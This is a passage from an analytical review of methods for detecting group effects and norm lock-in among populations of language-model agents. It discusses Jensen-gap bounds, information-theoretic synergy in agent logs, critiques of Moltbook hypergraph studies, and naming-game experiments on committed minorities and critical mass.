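The difference between the two versions of a rule is a Jensen gap: the average of a curved function minus the function of the average. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and let m be the mean of a member's log-odds over its meetings. The gap for that member is

J = average of σ(z) − σ(m)

Gu and colleagues derive an upper limit on its size in three steps.

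1. By Taylor's theorem, σ(z) = σ(m) + σ′(m)(z − m) + ½σ″(c)(z − m)² for some c between m and z.
2. Averaging over meetings removes the middle term, because the deviations z − m add up to zero. The squared deviations average to the variance of z.
3. With p = σ(z), the second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Its largest absolute value is √3/18, at p ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.79.

Half of √3/18 is √3/36, or about 0.048, so

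|J| ≤ (√3/36) × variance of z

For member 1 in the example, J is 0.611 − 0.731 = −0.120. The log-odds of 3 and −1 are each 2 away from their mean, so the variance is 4 and the limit is 0.192. A large variance allows a large gap, but the gap can still be small. Log-odds of −2 and 2 have the same variance, but their probabilities average to 0.5, which is also σ(0), so the gap is zero.

In the five-agent design, the mean variance was between 0.25 and 0.88 for MiniCPM5-2B, Phi4-mini and Qwen3.5-4B. This limits the average difference between the two versions of the size rule to about 1 to 4 percentage points. For the other three models, the variance was between 7 and 14, so the limit is too high to rule out any difference of practical interest.

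This calculation compares two versions of a rule with each other, not with the agents. It therefore cannot show by itself that contact counts are enough, although Gu and colleagues propose using it to tell this in advance. For MiniCPM5-2B in the five-agent design, the network version of the mean rule predicted no difference between the schedules, and the meeting-wise version predicted a typical difference of 0.9 points. The observed difference was 16.9 points. A small Jensen gap means that applying a given rule meeting by meeting will not improve its predictions, but an assessor still has to check the rule against at least a few real meetings.

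### What else differs between the schedules

Resizing cuts the number of meetings from 40 to 26 and doubles the number of arguments that a core member reads at once in the merged meetings. Longer text alone can weaken a peer's influence. In the debating experiment, one opponent shifted Granite4.2-3B's log-odds by 4.6 and LFM2.5-1.2B's by 3.8. Adding three neutral statements reduced these shifts by 2.2 and 2.4, though Gemma4-E2B's response to one opponent rose slightly. Some of the decline in influence per peer may therefore come from prompt length rather than the number of peers. An assessor could pad the smaller meetings with neutral text to equalise the length. Regrouping avoids this problem because every meeting it changes is still a trio, so it is the cleaner test despite its smaller effect.

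The analysis was also exploratory, because Gu and colleagues used saved measurements from a larger project whose confirmatory tests addressed other hypotheses. Results across further topics and models make a chance finding unlikely, but a new experiment with the comparison fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

Much of the regroup effect in LFM2.5-1.2B and Granite4.2-3B is pairwise influence that passes through a nonlinear function. Whether this counts as a group interaction depends on whether the analyst adds up log-odds or probabilities. *Consensus Dynamics and Opinion Formation on Hypergraphs* (2021) excludes such rules from its definition of a pairwise system because they apply a nonlinear function to a sum of influences. If a model follows such a rule, an assessor can still predict much of the group's behaviour from tests with one peer and a few measured weights, but must also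 know who attended each meeting. This method is easier than the exact pairwise rewriting discussed earlier, in which the weights of a nonlinear rule change with the agents' states.

The experiment measures responses after only one step from a fixed start, so it does not show where a group would end up. A change of 4 points could fade or grow once agents carry their new opinions into the next meeting. Neuhäuser, Lambiotte and Schaub (2021, *Consensus dynamics on temporal hypergraphs*) found that, in a mathematical model with nonlinear influence, the majority in the groups that met early had extra weight in the final consensus. A sequential version of the test would therefore have to randomise the order of the meetings as well as match the contacts, or an effect of order could be mistaken for an effect of size.

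## Finding group effects in records of agent activity

All the tests so far require control over what agents see or whom they meet, but an assessor of a system that is already running may have only its logs. The assessor can use information theory to measure how much several agents' states together reveal about what happens next, beyond what each reveals alone, or can reconstruct which agents met and analyse the resulting hypergraph. Both methods can point to possible group effects, but both also produce convincing false positives.

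### Synergy

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only X1 does not help predict Y, so I(X1;Y) = 0, and the same is true of X2. Someone who knows both can work out Y exactly, so I(X1,X2;Y) = 1 bit. Synergy is information that several sources provide only together.

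Most real cases mix synergy with other kinds of information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a framework that splits the total into four parts:

I(X1,X2;Y) = redundancy + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergy

Redundancy is information that either source provides by itself. I(X1;Y) is the redundancy plus what is unique to X1, and I(X2;Y) is the redundancy plus what is unique to X2. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one of the unknowns, usually redundancy. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and Riedl and Rosas consider none of them best for every purpose.

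The choice of measure changes the result for agent A in the invoice team, which drops its answer only if B and C both object. Suppose B and C each object half the time, independently of each other. Their objections together provide 0.81 bits of information about what A does, and each alone provides 0.31. A common definition takes redundancy to be the smaller of the two single-source values, which gives a synergy of 0.50 bits. Another measure counts only the information about A's action that could be disclosed without revealing anything about either source, and it gives 0.31 bits.

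Positive synergy does not prove a group interaction. Suppose A instead follows the linear rule discussed earlier and copies B or C at random, so their influences add up. B and C together provide 0.50 bits about A's action, while each alone provides 0.19. The joint information exceeds the sum of the separate amounts by 0.12 bits, so any decomposition without negative redundancy gives at least that much synergy, even though the rule is additive. Riedl and Rosas also warn against inferring a mechanism from synergy in behaviour. They suggest intervening on the system, or fitting models with more and more interaction terms and comparing the fit. For A, the model comparison would check whether adding a joint term for B and C improves predictions.

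### A guessing game without messages

Riedl (2025) applied this framework to groups of ten agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which appeared at ICLR 2026. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know the size of the group or one another's guesses. They all receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

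Identical agents usually fail at this game. If the target is 104 and all ten guess 10, the total is too low, and if all ten guess 11, it is too high. To win, the group could have six agents guess 10 and four guess 11, but they have to split up without communicating.

Riedl recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target, and how far the group's total was from the target. He reduced both to two levels, high and low. He then used time-delayed mutual information, which measures how much the state in one round reveals about the next, to calculate several quantities:

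- Emergence capacity is the synergy between two agents' current states about both agents' next states. A group's score is the median over all pairs.
- The practical criterion is I(V now; V next) minus the sum of I(X now; V next) over all agents, where V is the group's error and X is one agent's state. A positive value means that the group's error predicts itself better than the agents' separate predictions added together. The value can be negative even when synergy exists, because the sum counts redundant information once for every agent that carries it.
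- Triplet information is what three agents' current states together reveal about the group's next error. The triplet gain is how much this exceeds the information from the best pair among the three.

The main experiment had 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 for each of three prompts. The control prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a fictional identity for each agent. The third prompt also told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

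| Measure | Control | Persona | Persona, considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Triplet information above zero | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Triplet gain | slightly positive | about zero | about zero |

The practical criterion is useless for assessing a single group. Only about 3.5% of groups passed it individually at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence for the criterion comes from pooling hundreds of groups.

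Asking agents to consider one another made their states much more informative about the group's next error, but adding a third agent's state to the best pair gave no further information. Riedl concludes that alignment between pairs kept these groups stable. A pairwise model may still not be enough, because two agents whose states jointly determine a third agent's action, as B and C determine A's, would count as a pair here even though their effect on A is a group interaction.

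The game's scoring rule also makes the effect of one agent's guess depend on the other agents' guesses. Suppose the target is 104 and one agent raises its guess from 8 to 10. If the other nine guesses add up to 95, the feedback changes from "too low" to "too high". If they add up to 60, the feedback stays "too low". This dependence would exist with any model.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Evidence that the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy was inconclusive (p = 0.053). Among four other models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60% of groups with the control prompt, 75% with personas and 71% with the third prompt. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 11%, 14% and 5.5%, respectively. Riedl assigned the prompts at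 random, so differences between them are good evidence of the prompts' effects. The evidence that synergy affects success is weaker, because he did not vary synergy directly.

### How logs produce false synergy

Estimates of mutual information from short records tend to be too high. Suppose two agents choose high or low at random, and the log contains 15 transitions from one round to the next. The true mutual information between the pair's current and next states is zero, but an estimate from raw frequencies would average about 0.5 bits. With 150 transitions, the average would be about 0.04 bits. This bias grows quickly with the number of agents and levels, which is why Riedl used two levels and mostly studied pairs. He also smoothed the frequencies and compared each result with shuffled versions of the same record.

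Habits can look like synergy even with unlimited data. Suppose two agents never influence each other, and each keeps its previous choice 90% of the time. Each agent's current state provides 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next states, and the two together provide 1.06 bits. Both redundancy measures that Riedl used count 0.53 bits of this as shared, even though the agents are independent, so the calculated synergy is 0.53 bits.

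One of Riedl's shuffled controls cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and shuffles the blocks, keeping all agents' guesses from the same round together. The shuffling destroys much of each agent's habit. For the two independent agents, the shuffled record would have only 0.14 bits of synergy, so subtracting it would leave 0.39 bits of false synergy. An assessor could instead shift each agent's record by a different number of rounds, which preserves habits but breaks any connection between agents.

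In a stricter check, Riedl subtracted the guesses of a simulated agent that only follows the feedback, and sorted what remained into three levels. Only groups told to consider others still had significant emergence capacity (p = 0.025), and the other two conditions were far from significant. When he removed only a linear trend over time, however, the control and persona groups passed and the groups told to consider others failed. The apparent synergy in the control groups may therefore come from agents following the same feedback separately. In the tests with Qwen3, agents that kept reconsidering were told to repeat their last guess, which may have added the kind of habits that falsely show up as synergy in these measures.

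Common causes are a problem for any method that uses logs. Suppose A, B and C check invoices but never read one another's messages. In 10% of cases, there is clear evidence that A's first answer is wrong. A then drops it with probability 0.9, and B and C each object with probability 0.9. In the remaining cases, A drops its answer with probability 0.02, and the others each object with probability 0.1. The log will show that A drops its answer:

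- 2% of the time when neither objects
- 11% when only B or only C objects
- 81% when both object

If B and C had influenced A independently, the last figure would be about 19%. The log therefore seems to show a strong group effect, although no agent influenced another. Comparing only invoices with equally clear evidence would remove this apparent effect, but that is possible only if the log includes the evidence.

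### Turning threads into hyperedges

To build a hypergraph from a log, researchers must first decide what counts as a group interaction. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this for Moltbook, a forum launched in January 2026 where AI agents post and comment while people mostly watch. They collected 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments involving 174,458 active agents. Each hyperedge consisted of a post's author and everyone who commented in the same one-hour window.

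They compared the result with records of human contact. In the table, the Gini coefficient measures how unequally agents take part in groups. It is 0 when all agents belong to the same number of groups and approaches 1 when a few agents account for nearly all memberships. The participation score measures equality within groups, and a higher score means more equality.

| Record | Groups | Members per group | Gini | Participation score |
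|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 49,519 | 9.9 | 0.86 | 0.413 |
| Reddit | 46,293 | 2.9 | 0.21 | 0.524 |
| Physics co-authors | 50,000 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.552 |
| Stack Overflow | 27,713 | 2.6 | 0.10 | 0.581 |
| Conference, face to face | 249 | 67.9 | 0.37 | 0.691 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a few hub agents dominate Moltbook, turning group discussions into broadcasts to spectators. They call this "topological collapse" and argue that it prevents collective behaviour from spreading.

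Other studies support the claim about hubs. For example, Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all replies. The comparison with face-to-face contact is less convincing. The paper that makes it defines a face-to-face group as people who are all standing within 1.5 metres of one another, but an average group of 68 people could not stand that close together. Reddit is a more natural comparison for a forum, and its score is only 0.11 above Moltbook's, while the conference's is 0.28 above.

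Agents that comment in the same thread also may not have read each other's comments. *Interaction Theater* (2026) reports that 95% of Moltbook comments replied directly to the post and 5% to another comment. If nine agents each answered a post without reading the other answers, the author influenced each of them separately, but the method records one interaction among all ten. An operator who wants to study group effects should therefore log which messages each agent had in its prompt when it replied.

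Hou and Ji built a pairwise network of replies and found more clustering than in nearly all human networks. They also found fewer connected groups of three than in random networks with the same numbers of links per agent. Neither result shows whether three agents ever read one another's comments in the same thread, because the network records only replies between pairs.

### Missing comments

Lu and colleagues state that 93.5% of Moltbook posts received no replies. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that 93.5% of comments received no replies during the platform's first 3.5 days, while 94.6% of posts received at least one comment. In a larger sample, *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 59.6% of posts had no comments. Lu and colleagues may therefore have confused comments with posts.

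Missing data could be another reason. Lu and colleagues took their comments from a dataset called MoltNet, which according to *MoltNet* (2026) ends on 28 February, while their posts continue into March. If they used that version, every March post would appear to have no replies. Archives of the platform also disagree widely:

- *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts 11.25 million comments on 2.19 million posts over 60 days.
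- *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) contains 1.2 million comments on 2.6 million posts over 78 days.

Records of large threads are especially likely to be incomplete. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Moltbook returns at most 100 comments per request, and that the 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments hold about 62% of all comments. A study of group effects therefore has the least reliable data for the largest groups. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the platform did little or nothing early on to verify whether agents or people operated the accounts.

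Lu and colleagues flagged 66.1% of accounts as probable coordinated bots and say that removing them made the collapse worse. Removing them shrank the average group from 9.9 to 5.5 members, but participation became more equal, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.863 to 0.781.

They also compared Moltbook with 1,000 randomised hypergraphs that kept the number of groups per agent and the size of every group. This is a sensible way to test whether the same agents meet unusually often. But this procedure cannot change the Gini coefficient or the average group size, and the paper reports that both differ enormously from random. So they probably did not randomise the hypergraphs in the way they described.

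### What the participation score measures

Lu and colleagues call their score the Hyperedge Irreducibility Score, but it does not test whether a group's influence reduces to pairs. For a group of k agents, the published formula is

score = 1 − (sum of |d(i) − d(j)| over all pairs) / [k(k − 1) × average d]

where d(i) is the number of groups that agent i belongs to on the whole platform. Suppose five agents write one comment each in a thread, and one of them belongs to 100 threads while the other four belong only to this one. The score is about 0.05, although all five took part equally. If all five belong to the same number of threads, the score is 1, even if one of them writes nearly every comment. In neither case does the score depend on how the agents respond to one another.

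The study also placed 22 language models in small simulated forums with different schedules and found that the score was almost the same for every model. The schedule fixes the score before any model writes anything, yet Lu and colleagues treat this result as evidence that the structure of interaction matters more than the model. For example, in the hub schedule with 50 agents, the hub joins 13 threads per round and every other agent joins one. The published formula gives a score of 0.29 for a thread of five, but replacing k(k − 1) with k², as in the ordinary Gini coefficient, gives the 0.435 that the paper reports.

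When agents met in random pairs, all 22 models scored exactly 0.000. The score is defined only for groups of three or more, so this zero is set by convention. The paper gives no score for the Enron email records, which contain only pairs.

The models responded very differently to a proposed norm of stating a confidence level and using numbered points in technical discussions. Under identical conditions, nearly all GPT-5.4 agents ended up supporting the norm, while almost no GLM-5 agents did. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the geometry of interaction, not the agents' intelligence, is the binding constraint.

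### The amplification factor

To connect their measurements to the spread of behaviour, Lu and colleagues multiply the group term in the contagion equation of Iacopini and colleagues by

Φ = c × (1 + 2J) × (1 + CV²) × score

Here c measures how often three connected agents also meet as a group, J measures how much agents' contacts overlap, and CV is the standard deviation of the number of groups per agent divided by the mean. Φ is 0.65 for Moltbook and 1.25 for the conference. Replacing only Moltbook's participation score with the conference's raises Φ by 68%, but only because the formula for Φ multiplies by that score. This calculation does not test whether more equal participation would help a norm spread.

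The text also misreads the effect of unequal activity. It divides the difference in Φ among the four factors and interprets CV's contribution of −79% as hubs suppressing contagion. In the formula, however, greater inequality increases CV and therefore raises Φ. The contribution is negative because replacing Moltbook's very unequal activity with the conference's more equal activity lowers Φ. A higher CV by itself favours contagion, but inequality can also lower the participation score, so its total effect could be positive or negative.

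The main conclusion depends heavily on the model's other parameters. Across 500 combinations of these parameters, Φ for the conference was always more than 1.5 times the value for Moltbook, but only 31% of them gave the conference a tipping point and Moltbook none. The paper also compares the critical mass its model requires, more than 30% initial adopters, with a reply rate of 6.5%, but the share of posts that receive replies doesn't measure how many agents have adopted a norm.

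### Different rules for pairs and groups

Lu and colleagues ran 1,040 simulations with 100 rule-following agents to test whether group structure causes sudden transitions. They compared two pairwise schedules, groups of three, and groups of five, running each 20 times at each of 13 starting levels of norm adoption. When 5% of agents started with the norm, adoption ended at 90.8% in ordinary pairs and 1.6% in groups of three. When 15% started with it, adoption in groups of three reached 96.6%.

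The agents followed different rules under the different schedules. In a pair, an adopter converted its partner with probability 0.05. In a group of three, one adopter had no effect, but two always converted the third agent. The design therefore included reinforcement in groups but not in pairs. Agents also met different numbers of peers per round, about three in pairs, eight in groups of three and 16 in groups of five. A fair test would use the same response function throughout and keep the number of pair contacts fixed, as in the tests of meeting size described earlier.

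The published rules cannot produce the results either. They give agents no way to abandon the norm, yet adoption in groups of three fell from 5% to 1.6%. With five adopters among 100 agents and four meetings per agent, these rules would produce about 0.8 new adopters in the first round, and the number of adopters could only grow. If about 1.4% of adopters dropped the norm each round, adoption in pairs would settle near the reported 90.8%, but the norm would still spread from 5% in groups of three. The simulations must have used another rule that the paper does not describe.

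A norm that began with 5% of agents spread through pairs but not through groups. Even taken at face value, these results fit poorly with the idea that collective behaviour requires group interaction. If the norm were harmful, group interaction would have protected the population from a small number of initial adopters, as described earlier.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied a single AI platform, so they cannot tell whether its structure comes from the agents or from features such as its feed and thread ranking. Their experiments with language models had at most 100 agents, and they describe extrapolating to a platform of about a million agents as a hypothesis. The effect of removing bots has more than one possible explanation. Their causal claims rest on simulations, not on changes to a live platform. They also measured whether agents adopted a norm, which does not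 show how well a group would solve a problem together.

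## Judging whether a norm will lock in

A norm is locked in if a population keeps it after the reason for it is gone, and would have kept a rival norm just as firmly if it had started with that one. Persistence alone is weaker evidence of lock-in, because every agent may simply prefer the norm. In that case, giving each agent new instructions may be enough to change it.

Experiments on whether a norm will lock in mostly use the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name for something. In nearly all versions with AI agents, the agents meet only in pairs, so the results show how much lock-in can occur without agents meeting in larger groups.

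### Conventions from pair meetings

In the classical naming game, each agent keeps a list of names for the same object. Two random agents meet, and one says a name from its list. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. Repeated meetings eventually produce a common name for the whole population, although no agent aims for one.

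*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adapted the game for language models. Both agents in a pair choose a letter at the same time, and each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. Before choosing, each agent reads a record of its own choices, its partners' choices and the scores from its last few meetings (usually five). The prompt does not identify the partners or mention that a population exists.

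Populations of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 70B took longer. Agreement also emerged among 200 agents.

Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. Given only Q and M and no history, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. After two meetings, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The model responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Such asymmetries make M slightly more common, so agents meet it more often later and the population drifts towards it. Testing one agent without a history would not reveal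 this collective bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had settled on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other. The critical mass needed to flip the population ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five and were in a population of 48, where 2% is a single agent. For most models, the researchers also stopped after 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more rounds. With Llama 3.1, agreement on the weaker letter dissolved without any committed agents, so that letter had never locked in.

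AI agents may act like a committed minority among people even when no one instructs them to. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in mixed groups. A small share helped people agree on their own conventions, a medium share disrupted agreement, and a large share restored it around the agents' conventions. The agents used similar expressions from the start and changed them relatively little between rounds, while people resisted at first and gradually conformed.

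### More agents, more certain outcomes

In a study published in *PNAS* in August 2026, Flint and colleagues varied the number of agents. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and eleven pairs of socially loaded words such as "her" and "his". Agents remembered five meetings, which allows 1,365 different records. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each record, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations instead of querying the model every time.

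In populations of 24, interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had. In other cases it created a preference among neutral agents, or reversed an existing one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more tended towards "gay".

Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", they agreed on "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. The pattern also appeared when agents gave short reasons for their choices. However, when every agent sees the whole population, the majority force weakens as the population grows, and agreement becomes harder to reach.

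For very large populations, Flint and colleagues describe the dynamics with a mean-field equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The first term subtracts agents that leave state k when a new meeting enters their memory. In the double sum, x_i x_j is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i,j) is the probability that the meeting moves the first agent into state k. Each term in the sum contains a product of two shares because every meeting has two participants. Meetings of three would give products of three shares.

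The growing certainty is therefore an effect of population size, and even agents that ignore one another can produce a similar pattern. Suppose each agent independently votes for one word with a probability of 56%, and the majority wins. That word wins 59% of the time with 3 agents, 89% of the time with 101, and almost always with 1,001.

All these runs began with empty memories, so even a certain outcome shows only which word wins from scratch, not how firmly a population would hold the other word once it had agreed on it. The stability of the equation's fixed points is better evidence of lock-in. For most combinations of model and word pair, either word could be a stable point of agreement, or only the favoured word could. A large population can lock into the less favoured word only if agreement on that word is stable. Large Llama populations never settled on either word for two of the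 pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

### Whether memory turns pairs into groups

A critic could reply that these agents do respond to several peers at once, because each choice depends on up to five remembered partners. This is a good objection, and memory can indeed create lock-in by itself. Suppose that agents meet random partners in pairs, remember what the last five chose, and pick whichever option most of them chose. If a share x of all choices in a large population favours a new norm, an agent picks it with probability

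g(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

which is the chance that at least three of five random partners chose it. If a share p of the population is committed to the new norm, x settles where

x = p + (1 − p)g(x)

For small p, this equation has a solution in which most agents keep the old norm. That solution disappears when p exceeds about 16.5%, and the new norm takes over. With a memory of three partners, the critical mass is 11.1%. With a memory of one, agents copy their last partner, and any committed minority eventually wins. Longer memory therefore makes the old norm harder to displace, even though agents meet only in pairs.

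Such a majority rule is a group interaction, like the earlier example of agents that read four private messages. It is less clear that language models combine their memories of partners' choices in this way. In the published figures for Llama 3.1, changing the latest partner's choice from Q to M raised the probability that the agent would choose M by 45 percentage points in one history and by more than 90 in another. In log-odds, however, the increase was between about 7 and 9 in the three histories for which the rounded figures allow a calculation. Separate influences that add up in log-odds could therefore explain most of the difference between histories. The figures are not enough to settle this, because they do not cover all combinations of two partners' choices with the agent's own choices held fixed.

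*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) gives some support to the additive explanation. It compares the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash with two rules from game theory. In the rule that fit better, an agent estimates the chance b that its partner will pick a letter as the share of remembered partners who picked it. Choosing that letter is then worth 150b − 50 points on average, and the log-odds of choosing one letter over another are proportional to the difference in their values. Each remembered partner therefore contributes equally to the log-odds.

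The experiment also varied memory. In 432 runs, 16 agents, each with three fixed partners, chose among ten letters and remembered 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Longer memories left more letters in use at the end. In networks without separate clusters, the share of meetings that ended in a match fell from 99.6% with a memory of 2 to 85.2% with a memory of 10. In more clustered or centralised networks, it fell from 94.2% to 89.1%. With a memory of 10, the more clustered or centralised networks settled about three times faster than the others, but often on several local conventions. Norms can therefore lock in locally while the population as a whole still looks divided. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of 240 sampled decisions, so the individual responses are probably not specific to one model.

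The objection about memory is right that adding up separate changes in probability can fail even when agents meet only in pairs. But an assessor can handle this without a hypergraph by measuring how an agent responds to different records and then simulating the pair meetings, as Flint and colleagues did.

### Fixed partners and committed agents

Assuming random mixing can also change the result. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reused the response probabilities from the *PNAS* study and placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks. In the sparsest network, each agent had four fixed partners.

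Agreement took up to twelve times longer there than under random mixing, where any agent could meet any other. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always led to agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every run under random mixing, but "he" won every run when agents had four fixed partners.

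With fixed partners, Llama populations could also agree on "old" or "young", which they never did under random mixing at the sizes tested. To find out why, Passaro and colleagues kept each agent's number of partners the same but drew new partners before every meeting. With this change, no population reached agreement in any run. Because the number of partners was the same, repeated contact with the same neighbours must have caused the agreement.

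The researchers also measured the critical mass with committed agents placed at random positions in a population of 10,000. The table gives the median across word pairs, excluding norms that collapsed without any committed agents.

| Model | Norm under attack | Four fixed partners | Anyone can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Favoured word | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other word | 5.1% | 10.2% |
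| Phi-4 | Favoured word | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other word | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Favoured word | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Other word | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Favoured word | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other word | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For three of the four models, testing a norm with random mixing would overstate how safe it is in a sparse network. This may be partly because an agent's memory does not show which entries came from the same partner. An agent with four partners will on average have met only about three different ones in its last five meetings, so one committed neighbour can look like several independent sources.

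The position of the committed agents mattered even more. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. An assessor who reports a single critical mass for such a network should at least say where the committed agents were.

A norm that resists one rival can also yield to another. *Indirect tipping* measured the critical mass for every pair among eight conventions. In DeepSeek populations, a committed minority of 3% could replace one convention with another, while the reverse change needed more than 63%. An attacker may therefore be able to replace a convention by going through an intermediate one, with fewer committed agents at each step than a direct attack would need. However, the two minorities added up to less than the direct requirement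 in fewer than 10% of two-step routes. The calculation also assumes that each defeated convention disappears, which may not happen in a real population. Still, a high critical mass against one rival does not establish that a norm is secure.

### Beliefs that outlast their support

In all the experiments above, agents interact in pairs. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (October 2026), Banerjee and Moghaddas instead told each agent how many of its peers held a belief. They mainly used Qwen2.5-3B and repeated the tests with Mistral-7B. The beliefs were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model cannot look up and whose plausibility the researchers could vary.

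The probability of adopting a forecast followed an S-shaped curve as the number of endorsing peers rose from 0 to 10. Mistral became more likely than not to adopt a forecast of 22°C at 2.1 endorsements, 35°C at 5.2 and 45°C at 9.9. These thresholds also depended on prior beliefs, with Qwen needing more endorsements for 22°C if the prompt had mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap. The experiments also covered all 27 combinations of three levels each of plausibility, source reliability and agent personality. The separate effects of these three factors, added together, explained 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. An assessor might therefore get a reasonable first estimate of the threshold by varying one factor at a time.

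Banerjee and Moghaddas then ran three experiments with networks of 30 agents.

When 15% of agents initially believed a moderately plausible claim, some runs ended with almost all agents believing it and others with few. The paper takes this as a sign of bistability. But agents could not drop the claim once they believed it, each run stopped after 15 steps, and the random networks differed between runs. Chance and the time limit could therefore produce the same split without two stable states.

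**Clustered networks.** With a forecast of 36°C, 67% of agents were believers at the end in clustered networks and 43% in random ones, across 100 runs of each type. A clustered run had more believers than a random one in about 69% of possible comparisons, counting ties as half. The difference was smaller with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with Qwen on claims about commuting times (62% against 48%). These results support reinforcement by several neighbours as an explanation, because clustering makes an agent's neighbours more likely to adopt a claim together.

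**Hysteresis.** Here agents could also abandon the claim. The researchers raised the share of permanent believers from zero to 40% and then lowered it again. Once the whole population believed the claim, it continued to believe it even after the last permanent believer was removed. The area between the upward and downward curves was 0.067 for the plausible claim, 0.096 for the borderline claim and 0.252 for the implausible one. If both axes are shares, dividing by the 0.4 width of the ramp gives average gaps between the curves of about 17, 24 and 63 percentage points. The least plausible claim was therefore the hardest to establish, but once established it persisted as firmly as the others.

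This is the most direct demonstration of lock-in among language-model agents, but it does not show that groups caused it. The downward curve would also stay at the top if agents never dropped a belief, whatever their peers thought, even if a single exposure had been enough to spread it. An assessor needs to know how often an agent keeps the belief when none of its peers hold it. If it nearly always does, the lock-in happens within each agent and does not depend on the group.

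The standard prompt also told agents that they tend to accept a claim if enough trusted peers accept it, unless it is clearly false. The threshold in the S-shaped curve may therefore come partly from this instruction. The simulation also rescaled every neighbourhood to ten peers, so an agent with one believer among three neighbours read that about 3 of 10 peers believed the claim. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that this rescaling can misplace a tipping point. Both models are small and old by current standards, and with only 30 agents, chance could affect the results. The method is useful for testing current agents, but the experiments don't provide a threshold that an assessor could apply to them.

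### How larger meetings change the critical mass

Theory predicts that meeting size matters in the naming game. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) extends the classical game to meetings of any size. One agent says a name from its list to all the others. Under the unanimity rule, the meeting can agree only if every listener already knows the name, while under the union rule one listener is enough. If agreement is possible, it happens with probability β, and everyone then deletes all other names. Otherwise, listeners who lack the name add it. Committed agents never change their list.

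If β is 1, their equations for a large, randomly mixing population give a critical mass of about 10% in pairs. In meetings of three, it is about 12.5% under the unanimity rule and 7.7% under the union rule. More frequent meetings would speed up the process without changing these thresholds, so the differences come from what happens within each meeting. Larger meetings can therefore make a norm harder or easier to overturn, depending on how many listeners must already know the alternative.

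For smaller β, the old norm may not be stable. Suppose everyone uses name B except one agent, which knows both A and B and attends a meeting of k agents.

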